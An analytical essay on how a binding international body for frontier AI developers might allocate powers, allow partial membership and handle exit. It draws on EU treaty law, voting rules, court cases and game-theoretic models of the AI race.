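# Powers, partial membership and exit in an international body for frontier AI developers: what the European Union's design offers and where it fails

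## The proposal and the three design questions

A proposed binding international body for frontier AI developers (a "developers' body") would have the legal power to coordinate the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its designers would have to decide which powers members hand over, whether a member may belong to only part of the body, and on what terms a member may leave. The European Union has worked out answers to these questions for its member states over some seventy years, and its answers are probably the most detailed available.

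No international body for frontier AI developers exists yet, and the closest things to one are at the United Nations. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists a Global Digital Compact, which all 193 member states adopted in 2024, and two bodies that the General Assembly set up in August 2025. One is a scientific panel to assess evidence and the other is a dialogue to build agreement among countries, and neither can order a company to do anything.

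Some of the demand for a stronger body comes from the developers. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first of them to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). Four days later OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) that there should ultimately be an international organisation that makes coordinated action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed". In September, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published a plan for a slower pace, the four biggest labs endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

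### Why a developer does not slow down alone

Even if these companies want to go slower, they need an organisation to make them do it, and a small table shows most of the reason. Two companies, A and B, each choose between slowing down and racing. The numbers are invented. Higher numbers are better for the company, and A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
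| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing, because racing wins it the lead and the customers. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A by one point whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term to describe the position of both the labs and the countries behind them.

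A promise to slow down does not change the payoffs, since each company still gains a point by breaking it. A binding body would have to change them. Suppose it can detect racing and impose a penalty worth 2 points. A company that races then gets 2 instead of 4 if its rival slows, and −1 instead of 1 if its rival races, so slowing is the better choice in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, provided that a member cannot escape it by resigning just before it starts to race.

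Real developers may not face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose racing alone is so risky that its payoff in the table falls from 4 to 2. A developer then does best to slow if its rival slows, but still does best to race if its rival races. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call this a world of trust, in which both sides prefer a joint pause to a joint race but each fears being the only one to pause. They model states rather than developers, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Trust games appear in their model once the players consider a loss of control bad enough. If the players fear it less and are nearly level in capability, racing is the only stable outcome. Roussel and colleagues judge that the room for a joint pause is currently limited but growing. In a world of trust, a developers' body would need inspectors more than fines,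 because each member would want to slow if it knew the others were slowing.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model companies. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop (0) to top speed (1), while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* somewhere in between. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety research has reached, both firms run a risk of a disaster that ends the profits of both. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate β. The outcome turns on what the two economists call the effective hazard, one number for how dangerous it is to race away from the safety level:

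- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that start level with safety cannot keep pace with it for good.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing (advancing only as fast as safety does) are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing no longer is.

One of their worked examples sets α at 2, β at 1, *g* at 0.5 and the hazard at 0.9, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Both firms would be better off pacing. But if the rival races throughout, a leader that slows until the rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing alone therefore reduces the leader's earnings by about 1.5%.

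The same model supplies a serious argument against a binding body. If the hazard is great enough, firms that care only about profit will restrain themselves without any government. But the basic version assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress at once. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time, so a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In that version, restraint survives any delay if the hazard is above an upper cutoff, but over a middle range it survives only if the delay is short. Nobody has measured the effective hazard for real AI development, so nobody knows which range the industry is in. If it is in the middle range, a body that only shortened the delay would still be useful.

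There is little direct evidence on behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward in a race, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but carried a growing chance of a setback. Contrary to the paper's hypothesis, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not make participants significantly more careful. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In an analysis not planned in advance, participants took the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind. These results suggest that people respond more to their rival than to the level of risk. However, the setback hit only the player who had taken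 the risk, so the experiment leaves out the shared disaster that makes AI different.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The best-known appeal for a way out is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement by employees of frontier developers, published on 28 July. It says that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The Decoder, in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026), shortened this to the claim that no company or country can slow things down alone. The original wording is weaker and fits the table better, because company A can slow down, but doing so leaves it worse off.

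The AI workers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. They did not ask anyone to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, says they want the option of a pause, with a third party's support when the time comes, not a pause itself. Experts told Nolan this is because the labs want someone neutral to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The workers' statement contains no plan for an organisation and does not address membership or exit.

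*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user made on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes endorsements by OpenAI and Anthropic as companies and notes the absence of Elon Musk's xAI. It also reproduces a rough count of signatures as a share of staff: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind.

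The list is good evidence that senior people at rival companies accept the diagnosis, but weak evidence of what the companies would agree to, because an employee's signature doesn't commit the employer. OpenAI's endorsement also counts for slightly less than it seems to because, according to Axios, Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording.

The signatories also disagree on a remedy, as shown by comments The Decoder selected from the statement's website. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become too extensive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he considers having a plan better than panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the labs to design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in. Outside the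 companies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained, in remarks that Mowshowitz reprinted, that the whole text understates a danger to civilisation.

### Who the members would be

Schulman's preference and the statement's request point to different organisations. A government that wants to restrain developers in several countries would normally start from a treaty among states. The member states promise each other to impose certain rules on the developers in their territory through their own laws. A company has duties but no vote, and its government decides whether to leave. Most of the scholarly work assumes a similar arrangement. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions, from scientific panels to enforcement agencies, and defines international institutions to include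 only organisations and groupings of states.

Developers could instead sign a contract with one another. The companies would then be the members, and a court or an arbitrator would enforce their promises under ordinary national law. Parliaments would not have to ratify the contract, so it could take effect quickly. However, it would not bind a developer that declines to sign, and competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to slow development.

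In a mixed body, companies are members and have a say in the rules, while governments give those rules legal force or supervise the people who apply them. Some industries already have a national version, the self-regulatory organisation, which the industry runs and pays for under the supervision of a government agency.

### How much independence the members keep

Political theorists sort unions of states by how much independence the members give up. A confederation is a league of independent states that hand a few common tasks to a central body, which usually has to act through their governments. The United States was one from 1781 to 1789, when Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anybody. A federation, such as Germany or the United States today, is a single state whose constitution divides power between central and regional governments, and whose central laws apply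 directly to citizens. The members of a supranational organisation remain independent states but have agreed by treaty to obey its decisions, sometimes including those they voted against.

The European Union, the standard example of a supranational organisation, consists of 27 European states with a common market and a large body of shared law. It has traits of both a confederation and a federation. As in a confederation, its members created it by treaty, must all agree to change the treaty, keep their own armies, and may leave. As in a federation, a directly elected parliament and a council of national ministers pass laws together, the council often by majority vote, and many of those laws apply to people and companies without action by national parliaments. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what EU law means, and national courts generally apply it over conflicting national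 law.

The EU is an attractive model for a developers' body because it shows how members that keep their independence can come to accept binding decisions, and continue to accept them when a particular decision hurts their interests. A developer that joined would want to remain a separate company with its own owners and products, and the other members would need to know that it would comply. But every member of the EU is a state, and a mechanism that makes governments keep their commitments may not work on companies.

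### Powers, partial membership and exit

The founders first have to decide what the body may do. A competence is a legal power to make decisions in a defined field. Under the rule of conferral, a body has only the competences its members have given it, and the members keep all others. If developers or their governments confer a power to inspect data centres, the body cannot use it to set prices for AI services. Inspection is also hard to carry out. When Altman proposed an international forum in July, SiliconANGLE (2026) called enforcement the open question, because inspectors can physically examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, while developers train their models in data centres that outsiders can hardly see into. The voting rule also matters, because each member can veto the use of a power that needs everyone's consent. *International AI Institutions* leaves open the choice between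 consensus and majority voting, as well as the rules for updating a body's mandate as AI changes.

Partial membership means that a member accepts some of the duties and not others. An opt-out is an agreed exemption from a duty that binds the other members. Some opt-outs would be harmless, but a developer exempt from the speed limit itself would be in the position of company A in the bottom left cell of the table, which gets 4 while B keeps its word and gets 0. If the body refuses every exemption, however, a developer that dislikes one rule may stay outside, where none of the rules apply to it.

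An exit right is a member's legal right to leave an organisation or agreement. It usually comes with a notice period between announcing a withdrawal and its taking effect, during which the member must still follow the rules. The equivalent in a federation is a secession clause, a constitutional provision that sets out whether and how a part of the country may break away. An organisation can also suspend or expel a member. Suspension takes away some of the member's rights, such as its vote, but leaves it a member with duties. Expulsion ends the membership and normally the duties too. This is a problem for a body meant to restrain racing, because expelling a developer that races would normally free it from the body's rules.

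## How the European Union divides powers

The EU's member states define the powers they give it in two treaties of equal legal rank. The Treaty on European Union (TEU) contains the general principles. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is much longer and sets out the EU's powers and the voting rule for each policy field.

### Conferral, subsidiarity and proportionality

The division of powers starts with the principle of conferral in Article 5 of the TEU (European Union, 2020). The EU may use only the powers its members have given it, and only to reach the objectives set out in the treaties. Among the powers that the states keep, Article 4 singles out national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State".

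Under the principle of conferral, every EU law has to name the treaty article it rests on, known as its legal basis. A government that thinks the article does not cover the law can ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul it. Germany did this after the EU banned almost all tobacco advertising in 1998. The member states had given the EU power to remove obstacles to trade between them, but had forbidden it to harmonise their laws for health reasons alone. In 2000 the Court annulled the ban, partly because forbidding cinema advertisements and posters did nothing to help trade. The EU then passed a narrower ban on advertising that crosses borders, such as newspaper advertising, and the Court upheld it in 2006.

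Subsidiarity can stop the EU from using a competence it has, but it is a fairly weak limit. The EU may act only if the member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* explains that this test does not apply to the EU's exclusive competences, where the states could not act instead. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft law. If the objections reach a third of the parliaments' votes, the Commission (the EU's executive) must reconsider the draft, but it can keep it if it gives reasons. Parliaments reached that threshold three times between 2009 and 2016, and the Commission withdrew only one of the three drafts, a law on the right to strike.

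Under the principle of proportionality, the content and form of an EU measure must not exceed what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives. If a duty to report accidents would be enough, the EU should not require a licence.

### Exclusive, shared and supporting competences

Articles 2 to 6 of the TFEU sort the EU's competences into classes. The three main classes differ in what member states may still do on their own.

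| Class | Who may make binding law | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | The EU alone, unless it authorises the states to act | Trade agreements with other countries |
| Shared | Both, but the states only where the EU has not acted | Environment |
| Supporting | The states; the EU may fund, advise and coordinate | Education |

Besides trade policy, the short list of exclusive powers contains the customs union, the competition rules that the common market needs, monetary policy for the countries that use the euro, and the conservation of fish stocks. In most of these fields, separate national rules would defeat the purpose. A customs union, for example, requires all 27 members to charge the same tariffs on goods from outside it.

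Most EU law falls under shared competence, where member states can generally legislate only on what the EU has left alone. When the EU sets an exhaust limit for new cars, for example, a state loses the power to set its own. If the EU repeals its law, the power returns to the states. In environmental policy, however, a state may keep or introduce stricter protection than the EU requires, and in research and space policy the EU can run its own programmes without displacing national ones. The EU's AI Act of 2024 rests mainly on the power to regulate the common market, which is a shared competence.

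Under a supporting competence, the EU can spend money and influence national policy but has little power to make law. For instance, it can pay for students to study abroad, but it cannot harmonise school curricula. Economic policy coordination and the common foreign and security policy fall outside the three classes and have their own rules.

### Filling gaps

Article 352 of the TFEU lets the EU fill gaps in its powers. If the EU needs to act within its existing policies to reach one of its objectives, and the treaties have not provided the power, the Council (the national ministers) can still adopt the measure. The Council must act unanimously, on a proposal from the Commission and with the consent of the European Parliament. It cannot use the article to pursue foreign policy aims, or to harmonise national laws where the treaties rule that out.

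The states used an earlier version of this clause to pass environmental laws in the 1970s and early 1980s, before the treaties mentioned the environment. In 1996 the Court held that the European Community could not use the clause to join the European Convention on Human Rights, because a step of that size required a treaty amendment. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that the German minister may vote for a measure under the clause only after the German parliament has passed a law approving it.

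Gaps would be a bigger problem for a developers' body than for the EU, because AI changes quickly and its rules tend to rely on proxies, such as the computing power used in training. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example of a proxy failing. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, which the treaty did not forbid. The two sides did not agree to ban such missiles until 1979. Under conferral, the power to close a gap like this stays with the members, and if they must act unanimously, the member that benefits from the gap can veto the change.

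The AI Act contains a better device for this purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold dates quickly because smaller models keep getting more capable. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Commission can adjust such thresholds through a delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law. The change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Opponents therefore need a majority to block an update, whereas under Article 352 a single government can stop it.

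### Who proposes, who votes and how

Almost every EU law begins as a proposal from the Commission, which has one member from each state, none of whom may take instructions from a government. The Parliament and the Council can amend the proposal, and it becomes law when both adopt the same text. The Council passes about 80% of EU laws by qualified majority, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. Two conditions apply at once:

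- At least 55% of the member states vote in favour, which at present means 15 of the 27.
- Those states represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

An abstention counts as a vote against. If the proposal does not come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72%.

States that together have more than 35% of the population can block a proposal, but only if there are at least four of them. This protects the small states from the large ones. Germany, France and Italy have 46.8% of the population between them, but they need a fourth state to block a law, though it can be one as small as Malta. The population condition also protects the large states, since the 15 smallest members have less than 14% of the population and cannot pass anything on their own.

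Each state keeps a veto in the fields that member states consider most sensitive. The Council of the EU's list of these fields includes foreign and security policy, the admission of new members, the EU's long-term budget and indirect taxes. An abstention does not block the decision in these votes.

#### The Mercosur vote

On 9 January 2026 the Council voted on a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc whose members in the deal are Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. France, Poland, Hungary, Austria and Ireland voted against and Belgium abstained, as reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mercosur, green light from the majority of EU countries to the agreement*. The other 21 states voted in favour. The official populations for 2026 are in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), and adding them up gives this result:

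| | States | Population | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 21 | 309,991,534 | 68.6% |
| Against or abstaining | 6 | 142,171,440 | 31.4% |
| Needed to pass | 15 | 293,905,933 | 65% |
| In favour if Italy had refused | 20 | 250,356,332 | 55.4% |

The agreement passed the first condition easily and the second by about 16 million people, so the support of Italy, with 59.6 million, was decisive. In December the text had failed to reach a qualified majority, according to Belga News Agency's *EU member states approve Mersocur free trade agreement*, and the Commission offered changes to win Italy over. One change lowered the increase in farm imports that triggers an investigation from 8% to 5%. On these figures, any one of Germany, Spain, Romania or the Netherlands could also have blocked the agreement by switching sides. Majority voting removes a member's veto, but a large member can still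 win concessions when the vote is close.

The class of competence decided which voting rule applied to the agreement with Mercosur. The full agreement also covers matters that belong to the states, so it needs unanimity in the Council and ratification by all 27 countries. France alone could therefore have stopped it. The Commission put the trade provisions, which fall under exclusive competence, into a separate interim agreement that needed only a qualified majority and the European Parliament's consent. In the European Parliament's *Request for opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026), members voiced concern that this split might breach the principle of conferral and deprive national parliaments of their say. They voted 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to refer the question to the Court, according to the European Parliament's *EU-Mercosur* (2026).

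Poland has also sued to annul the Council's decision. It asked for the agreement to be suspended in the meantime, but the Court's Vice-President refused in September because Poland had not shown that waiting would cause serious and irreparable damage. Showing that a measure may be unlawful is not enough to meet that standard, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026). The agreement has applied provisionally since 1 May 2026, and the opinion that the Parliament requested could take until early 2028, according to MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026). The EU may therefore use a power whose legal basis is in doubt for well over a year before the Court rules on it.

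Contested votes of this kind are still the exception. In *A year of Council votes* (2026), the political scientist Nicolai von Ondarza counted 97 public Council votes between July 2025 and July 2026. Of these, 52 were unanimous, 19 had abstentions but no votes against, and 26 had at least one vote against. In some earlier years, up to 90% of votes passed without a vote against. Even Hungary, the state most often outvoted, sided with the majority 84% of the time. These figures overstate agreement, because the Council usually votes only once a deal is close and many votes are not public. The Mercosur vote is evidently missing, since the count shows Ireland as never outvoted. It is still reasonable to think that governments accept majority rule partly because other governments seldom use it against them, and that a developers' body that regularly outvoted the same member could not count on that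 member to accept it as readily.

### Direct effect and primacy

A majority decision has little effect if the outvoted governments can ignore it at home. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in two early rulings. In 1963 the Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos objected to a customs duty that the Netherlands had raised in breach of the treaty. The Dutch government argued that the treaty created obligations only between states. The Court disagreed and held that clear and unconditional treaty rules give people and companies rights they can rely on in national courts, a principle known as direct effect. A year later, in a case that began when an Italian lawyer refused to pay an electricity bill, the Court established the principle of primacy, under which EU law takes precedence over national law, including laws passed later.

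Together these rulings let companies police each other's compliance with EU law by suing in ordinary national courts. In 2002 the Court considered a case in which one fruit trader in Britain accused another of selling grapes under the wrong variety name, in breach of an EU regulation. It held that a trader must be able to enforce such a rule against a competitor in a civil court. If a developers' body had rules with the same effect, a developer that suspected a rival of training above the limit could sue it without waiting for the body to act.

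The states mention primacy only in a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty of 2007, not in the main text of the treaties. The declaration refers to the Court's case law. Most national constitutional courts accept primacy with reservations, mainly about the limits of the EU's powers.

### The dispute over the last word

The Court of Justice considers itself the only court that can declare an EU measure invalid. If national courts could do so, it argues, EU law would differ from country to country, and every member could look to its own judges for an exemption. Germany's Constitutional Court starts from the principle of conferral, under which the EU has only the powers that its members have transferred to it. A measure that goes beyond what the German parliament agreed to transfer therefore has no force in Germany, and the court argues that German judges must be able to check whether a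 measure does so. Both arguments are coherent, but both solutions have an obvious flaw. Giving the Court of Justice the final say lets an EU institution decide how far the EU's powers reach, while giving it to national courts allows 27 countries to reach different answers.

The disagreement became an open conflict over bond purchases. In 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) began buying government bonds on a large scale to raise inflation, and by 2020 it held more than €2 trillion of them under the programme. A group of Germans complained to Germany's Constitutional Court that the purchases were economic policy, which the states had kept, rather than monetary policy, which they had conferred on the Union. The Constitutional Court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which approved the programme in December 2018.

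On 5 May 2020 the German judges rejected that answer by seven votes to one. They objected that the Court of Justice had not required the ECB to weigh the programme's monetary aim against its economic side effects, such as those on savers, house prices and government debt. They called the ruling incomprehensible and objectively arbitrary, and held that both the Court and the ECB had exceeded their powers. They ruled that Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part within three months unless the ECB showed that the programme was proportionate.

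Three days later, the Court of Justice repeated in a press release that it alone can rule an EU measure invalid. Over the summer, the ECB released documents showing how it had weighed the side effects, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases went on. The Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany in June 2021 and closed them in December, after the German government formally affirmed the primacy of EU law and promised to do what it could to prevent a repeat. But a government cannot give orders to its constitutional court, and the German judges have never withdrawn their claim, so the two sides have avoided a rupture mainly by being careful with each other.

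### Limits on handing powers to an agency

The EU also limits the powers its institutions may delegate. The leading case comes from the European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's forerunner. Its executive, the High Authority, had let two bodies, set up by steel companies under Belgian private law, run a scheme for subsidising imported scrap iron. These bodies calculated the levy each steelmaker owed. Meroni, a steelmaker in Milan, refused to pay.

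In 1958 the Court of Justice annulled the demand and set out what lawyers now call the Meroni doctrine. An institution cannot delegate powers it does not have, or free the recipient from duties that bind the institution, such as giving reasons and answering to the Court. It may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can check against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion to choose between policy aims, because that would transfer responsibility for the choice to people the treaty did not give it to.

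The Court loosened the doctrine in 2014, in case C-270/12. After the financial crisis, the EU had given its securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the power to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, which can speed up a market panic. The United Kingdom asked the Court to strike the power down, arguing among other things that a ban on short selling involves the kind of policy judgement that Meroni forbids. An adviser to the Court, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, also thought the power should be struck down, but because he believed it needed the gap-filling clause as its legal basis. Using that clause would have given the United Kingdom a veto.

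The Court upheld the power because the law strictly limited it. ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or stability that had cross-border effects, and only if national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other authorities first, and each ban lapsed after three months unless ESMA renewed it. The Court also noted that ESMA, unlike the scrap iron bodies, was a public body created by the EU legislature. An agency may therefore take some difficult decisions if the law sets precise conditions and a court can review what the agency decides.

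The same choice came up with the AI Act. Novelli and colleagues compare keeping enforcement inside the Commission, giving it to a separate agency, and combining the two, which they prefer as the most robust option. For a developers' body, the Meroni doctrine suggests how to divide decisions between the members and the technical staff. Staff could run a predefined test and declare that a model had failed it, but the members, or a board that answers to them, would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

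### A worked allocation for a developers' body

These principles are easier to judge when applied to specific powers. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) is probably the best guide to which AI issues need international handling. It assesses nine policy areas for harm that crosses borders, companies' opportunities to move to wherever the rules are weakest, differences in governments' ability to regulate, and the need for systems and standards to work together. It finds a strong case for international action on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, the labelling of AI-generated content, and oversight of the companies that supply computing power. The case is weaker or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, the distribution of chips, and bias.

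The allocation below is the author's own illustration, not a published proposal. "Reserved" means that the power stays with the members.

| Power | Class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Exclusive | A member with a looser limit gains a head start on all the others |
| Model testing | Shared, with a common minimum | Results must be comparable, but members may find better tests |
| Incident reporting | Shared, with a common minimum | One developer's accident is a warning to the rest |
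| Security rules | Shared, with a common minimum | A stolen model can help a racer outside the body |
| Pricing | Reserved | Common prices would not make training safer |
| Product choice | Reserved | Different products do not undermine a common limit |

Training limits are the only power here that has to be exclusive. As with the customs union, a separate rule for one member would defeat the purpose of the common rule. A developer could still train less than the limit allows, because the body would set only a maximum. Dennis and colleagues did not assess training limits, so the case for making this power exclusive rests on the incentives in the race, where a developer does best if it alone speeds up. They do support overseeing suppliers of computing power, which is relevant to how the body could check compliance.

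Power over model testing should not be exclusive, because the body's tests could go out of date and nobody else would be allowed to require better ones. Without exclusive power, a developer might choose the tests it expects to pass, but a common minimum would solve most of that problem. *Should artificial intelligence governance be centralised?*, which draws on the history of other international regimes, warns that a central institution can be slow and brittle. It also finds that such a body has trouble combining strict rules with wide participation, which is another reason to keep the list of exclusive powers short.

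The research most directly supports a common system for incident reports. A shared competence would let a home state keep demanding its own reports, which it would probably insist on anyway. Security rules are harder, because governments will regard the theft of a powerful model by a foreign intelligence service as a national security matter. The EU's experience suggests the founders should define the national security exception narrowly. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law on data retention simply by invoking national security.

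Pricing and product choice fail the subsidiarity test because each developer can manage them alone. Competition law also treats an agreement on prices between rivals as a cartel.

The EU's voting rule would need changes before a developers' body could use it to set a limit. In a body with four members, the EU's blocking minority of four would require every member to object. Population has no clear equivalent among developers, and weighting votes by computing power would favour those with the most capacity to race. In a body with five members, a simple requirement of four votes to pass a limit would let any two members block it, but no member could block it alone.

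#### Disputed cases

Some measures would not fit clearly into one class. For example, if the body banned the release of a model because it had failed a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, the developer might call the ban interference with product choice, while the body might call it part of model testing. The Court of Justice settles similar disputes about legal basis by looking at a measure's main aim and content. Under that approach, the ban would be allowed because it aims to prevent a danger, but an order to release fewer chatbots would not be.

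A harder dispute might arise if a developer stayed within its training limit but used thousands of AI agents internally to speed up its research, which is the acceleration that the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories fear. A competence over "training" might not cover that. The founders could avoid this gap by defining the competence by its purpose, as the power to limit how fast members increase their models' capabilities, and by letting the body update the technical thresholds unless a majority objects.

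An independent tribunal should rule on such cases. If the body's board decided, the body would judge its own powers, and if each home state's courts decided, the limit would soon differ between developers. The tribunal would have to be faster than the EU's courts. Novelli and colleagues expect developers to contest their classification under the AI Act, as the retailers Zalando and Amazon did under the EU's law on online platforms, and warn that wealthy ones could use litigation to delay the stricter rules. Zalando sued in June 2023 and lost in September 2025, and a delay of that length would outlast several generations of models. The tribunal could have perhaps sixty days to rule, and the limit would apply in the meantime unless the developer proved serious and irreparable damage. That standard would need careful definition, because a developer could argue that any lost lead is irreparable.

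The highest court of a home state might still refuse to accept the tribunal's ruling, as the German judges did in 2020. No treaty wording can rule this out completely, but the founders could make it less likely by requiring the body to publish, with every limit, how it weighed the safety gain against the burden on members. The German judges objected to the lack of such an explanation, and supplying one was enough to end the crisis.

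## Partial membership: opt-outs and groups that go further

Many EU laws do not apply in every member state. When governments have failed to agree on a common rule, they have often let a reluctant member stay out or a keener group go ahead. The founders of a developers' body would come under pressure to do the same. *International Unions* (Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, 2005) offers an economic argument for allowing such exceptions. It models countries that centralise policies whose effects cross borders, and finds that insisting on uniform policies makes a union smaller, can keep new members out and leads to too much centralisation. It is hard to tell, though, which exemptions a union can safely allow.

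### Opt-outs and outer circles

Denmark has the oldest and best-known opt-outs. In June 1992 its voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU and prepared the single currency. All twelve member states had to ratify the treaty, so the other eleven offered Denmark exemptions from the single currency, defence, supranational cooperation on justice and policing, and EU citizenship. The Danes approved the treaty on these terms in 1993. The citizenship exemption soon became redundant, but the other three had practical effects.

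Danish governments have struggled to give up the exemptions because they put each change to a referendum. Voters rejected the euro in 2000. On 3 December 2015 the government asked them to replace the general exemption on justice with a right to choose which EU justice laws to join, and 53% said no. As a result, Denmark lost its full membership of Europol, the EU's police agency, in 2017. It had to negotiate a separate agreement that gives it access to Europol's information but no vote on the agency's board. On 1 June 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 67% voted to end the defence opt-out.

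Ireland has the arrangement that Danish voters turned down. When the Commission proposes a law on asylum, policing or criminal justice, Ireland has three months to decide whether to take part, and it may join later. It used this right in 2024 to join most of the EU's asylum reform. Because Ireland has an older open-border arrangement with the United Kingdom, it also stays outside the Schengen area, whose members have abolished routine passport checks at their shared borders.

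An opt-out often gives a country less independence than it appears to. Denmark kept its own currency but ties the krone closely to the euro, so its central bank usually follows the ECB's interest rates but has no vote on them. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig's *Differentiated Integration in the European Union* reviews research which found that Denmark and the United Kingdom, then still a member, adopted EU laws even in fields that their opt-outs covered. It also found that their officials kept some influence in those fields because of an informal habit of seeking consensus.

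The European Economic Area (EEA) extends the EU's single market to three non-members: Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Norway and Iceland have followed most single-market rules since 1994 and Liechtenstein since 1995, but none of them follows the EU's farm, fisheries or customs policies. The EU consults experts from these countries when it drafts a law, but the countries have no vote on it. They may refuse to adopt a new rule, in which case the related part of the agreement can be suspended for them. Norway announced in 2011 that it would reject a law on postal competition, but a new government dropped the refusal two years later.

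At the start of 2026, participation in the main arrangements was as follows.

| Arrangement | Running since | EU states taking part | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area | 1994 | All 27 | Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway |
| Schengen area | 1995 | 25 (not Cyprus or Ireland) | Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland |
| Euro | 1999 | 21 (not Czechia, Denmark, Hungary, Poland, Romania or Sweden) | No full members |
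| Unitary patent | 2023 | 18 | None |

Only Denmark has a formal right to stay out of the euro. Sweden promised to adopt it, but its voters rejected it in 2003. Sweden has since avoided meeting one of the entry conditions by keeping its currency out of the EU's exchange-rate mechanism, and nobody has forced it to join.

### Enhanced cooperation

An opt-out lets a member do less than the rest. Enhanced cooperation is the procedure by which a group of member states does more, using the EU's own institutions. Article 20 of the European Union's TEU contains the main conditions, and the European Union's *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*, a part of the TFEU, contains the details in Articles 326 to 334. Outside foreign policy, which has its own version, the procedure runs as follows:

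1. The EU first tries to act as a whole. The Council may authorise a smaller group only as a last resort, once it has established that all the members together cannot reach the aim within a reasonable period.
2. At least nine states send the Commission a request that sets out the scope and objectives of their plan. The plan cannot concern a field of exclusive competence.
3. The Commission decides whether to make a proposal. If it declines, it must give the states its reasons.
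4. The European Parliament gives its consent and the Council authorises the group, normally by a qualified majority of all 27 states.
5. The group makes its laws. Every minister may join the discussion, but only the participants vote, and where the treaties require unanimity, only their votes count. The laws bind the participants alone, and they pay for them, apart from the institutions' administrative costs.
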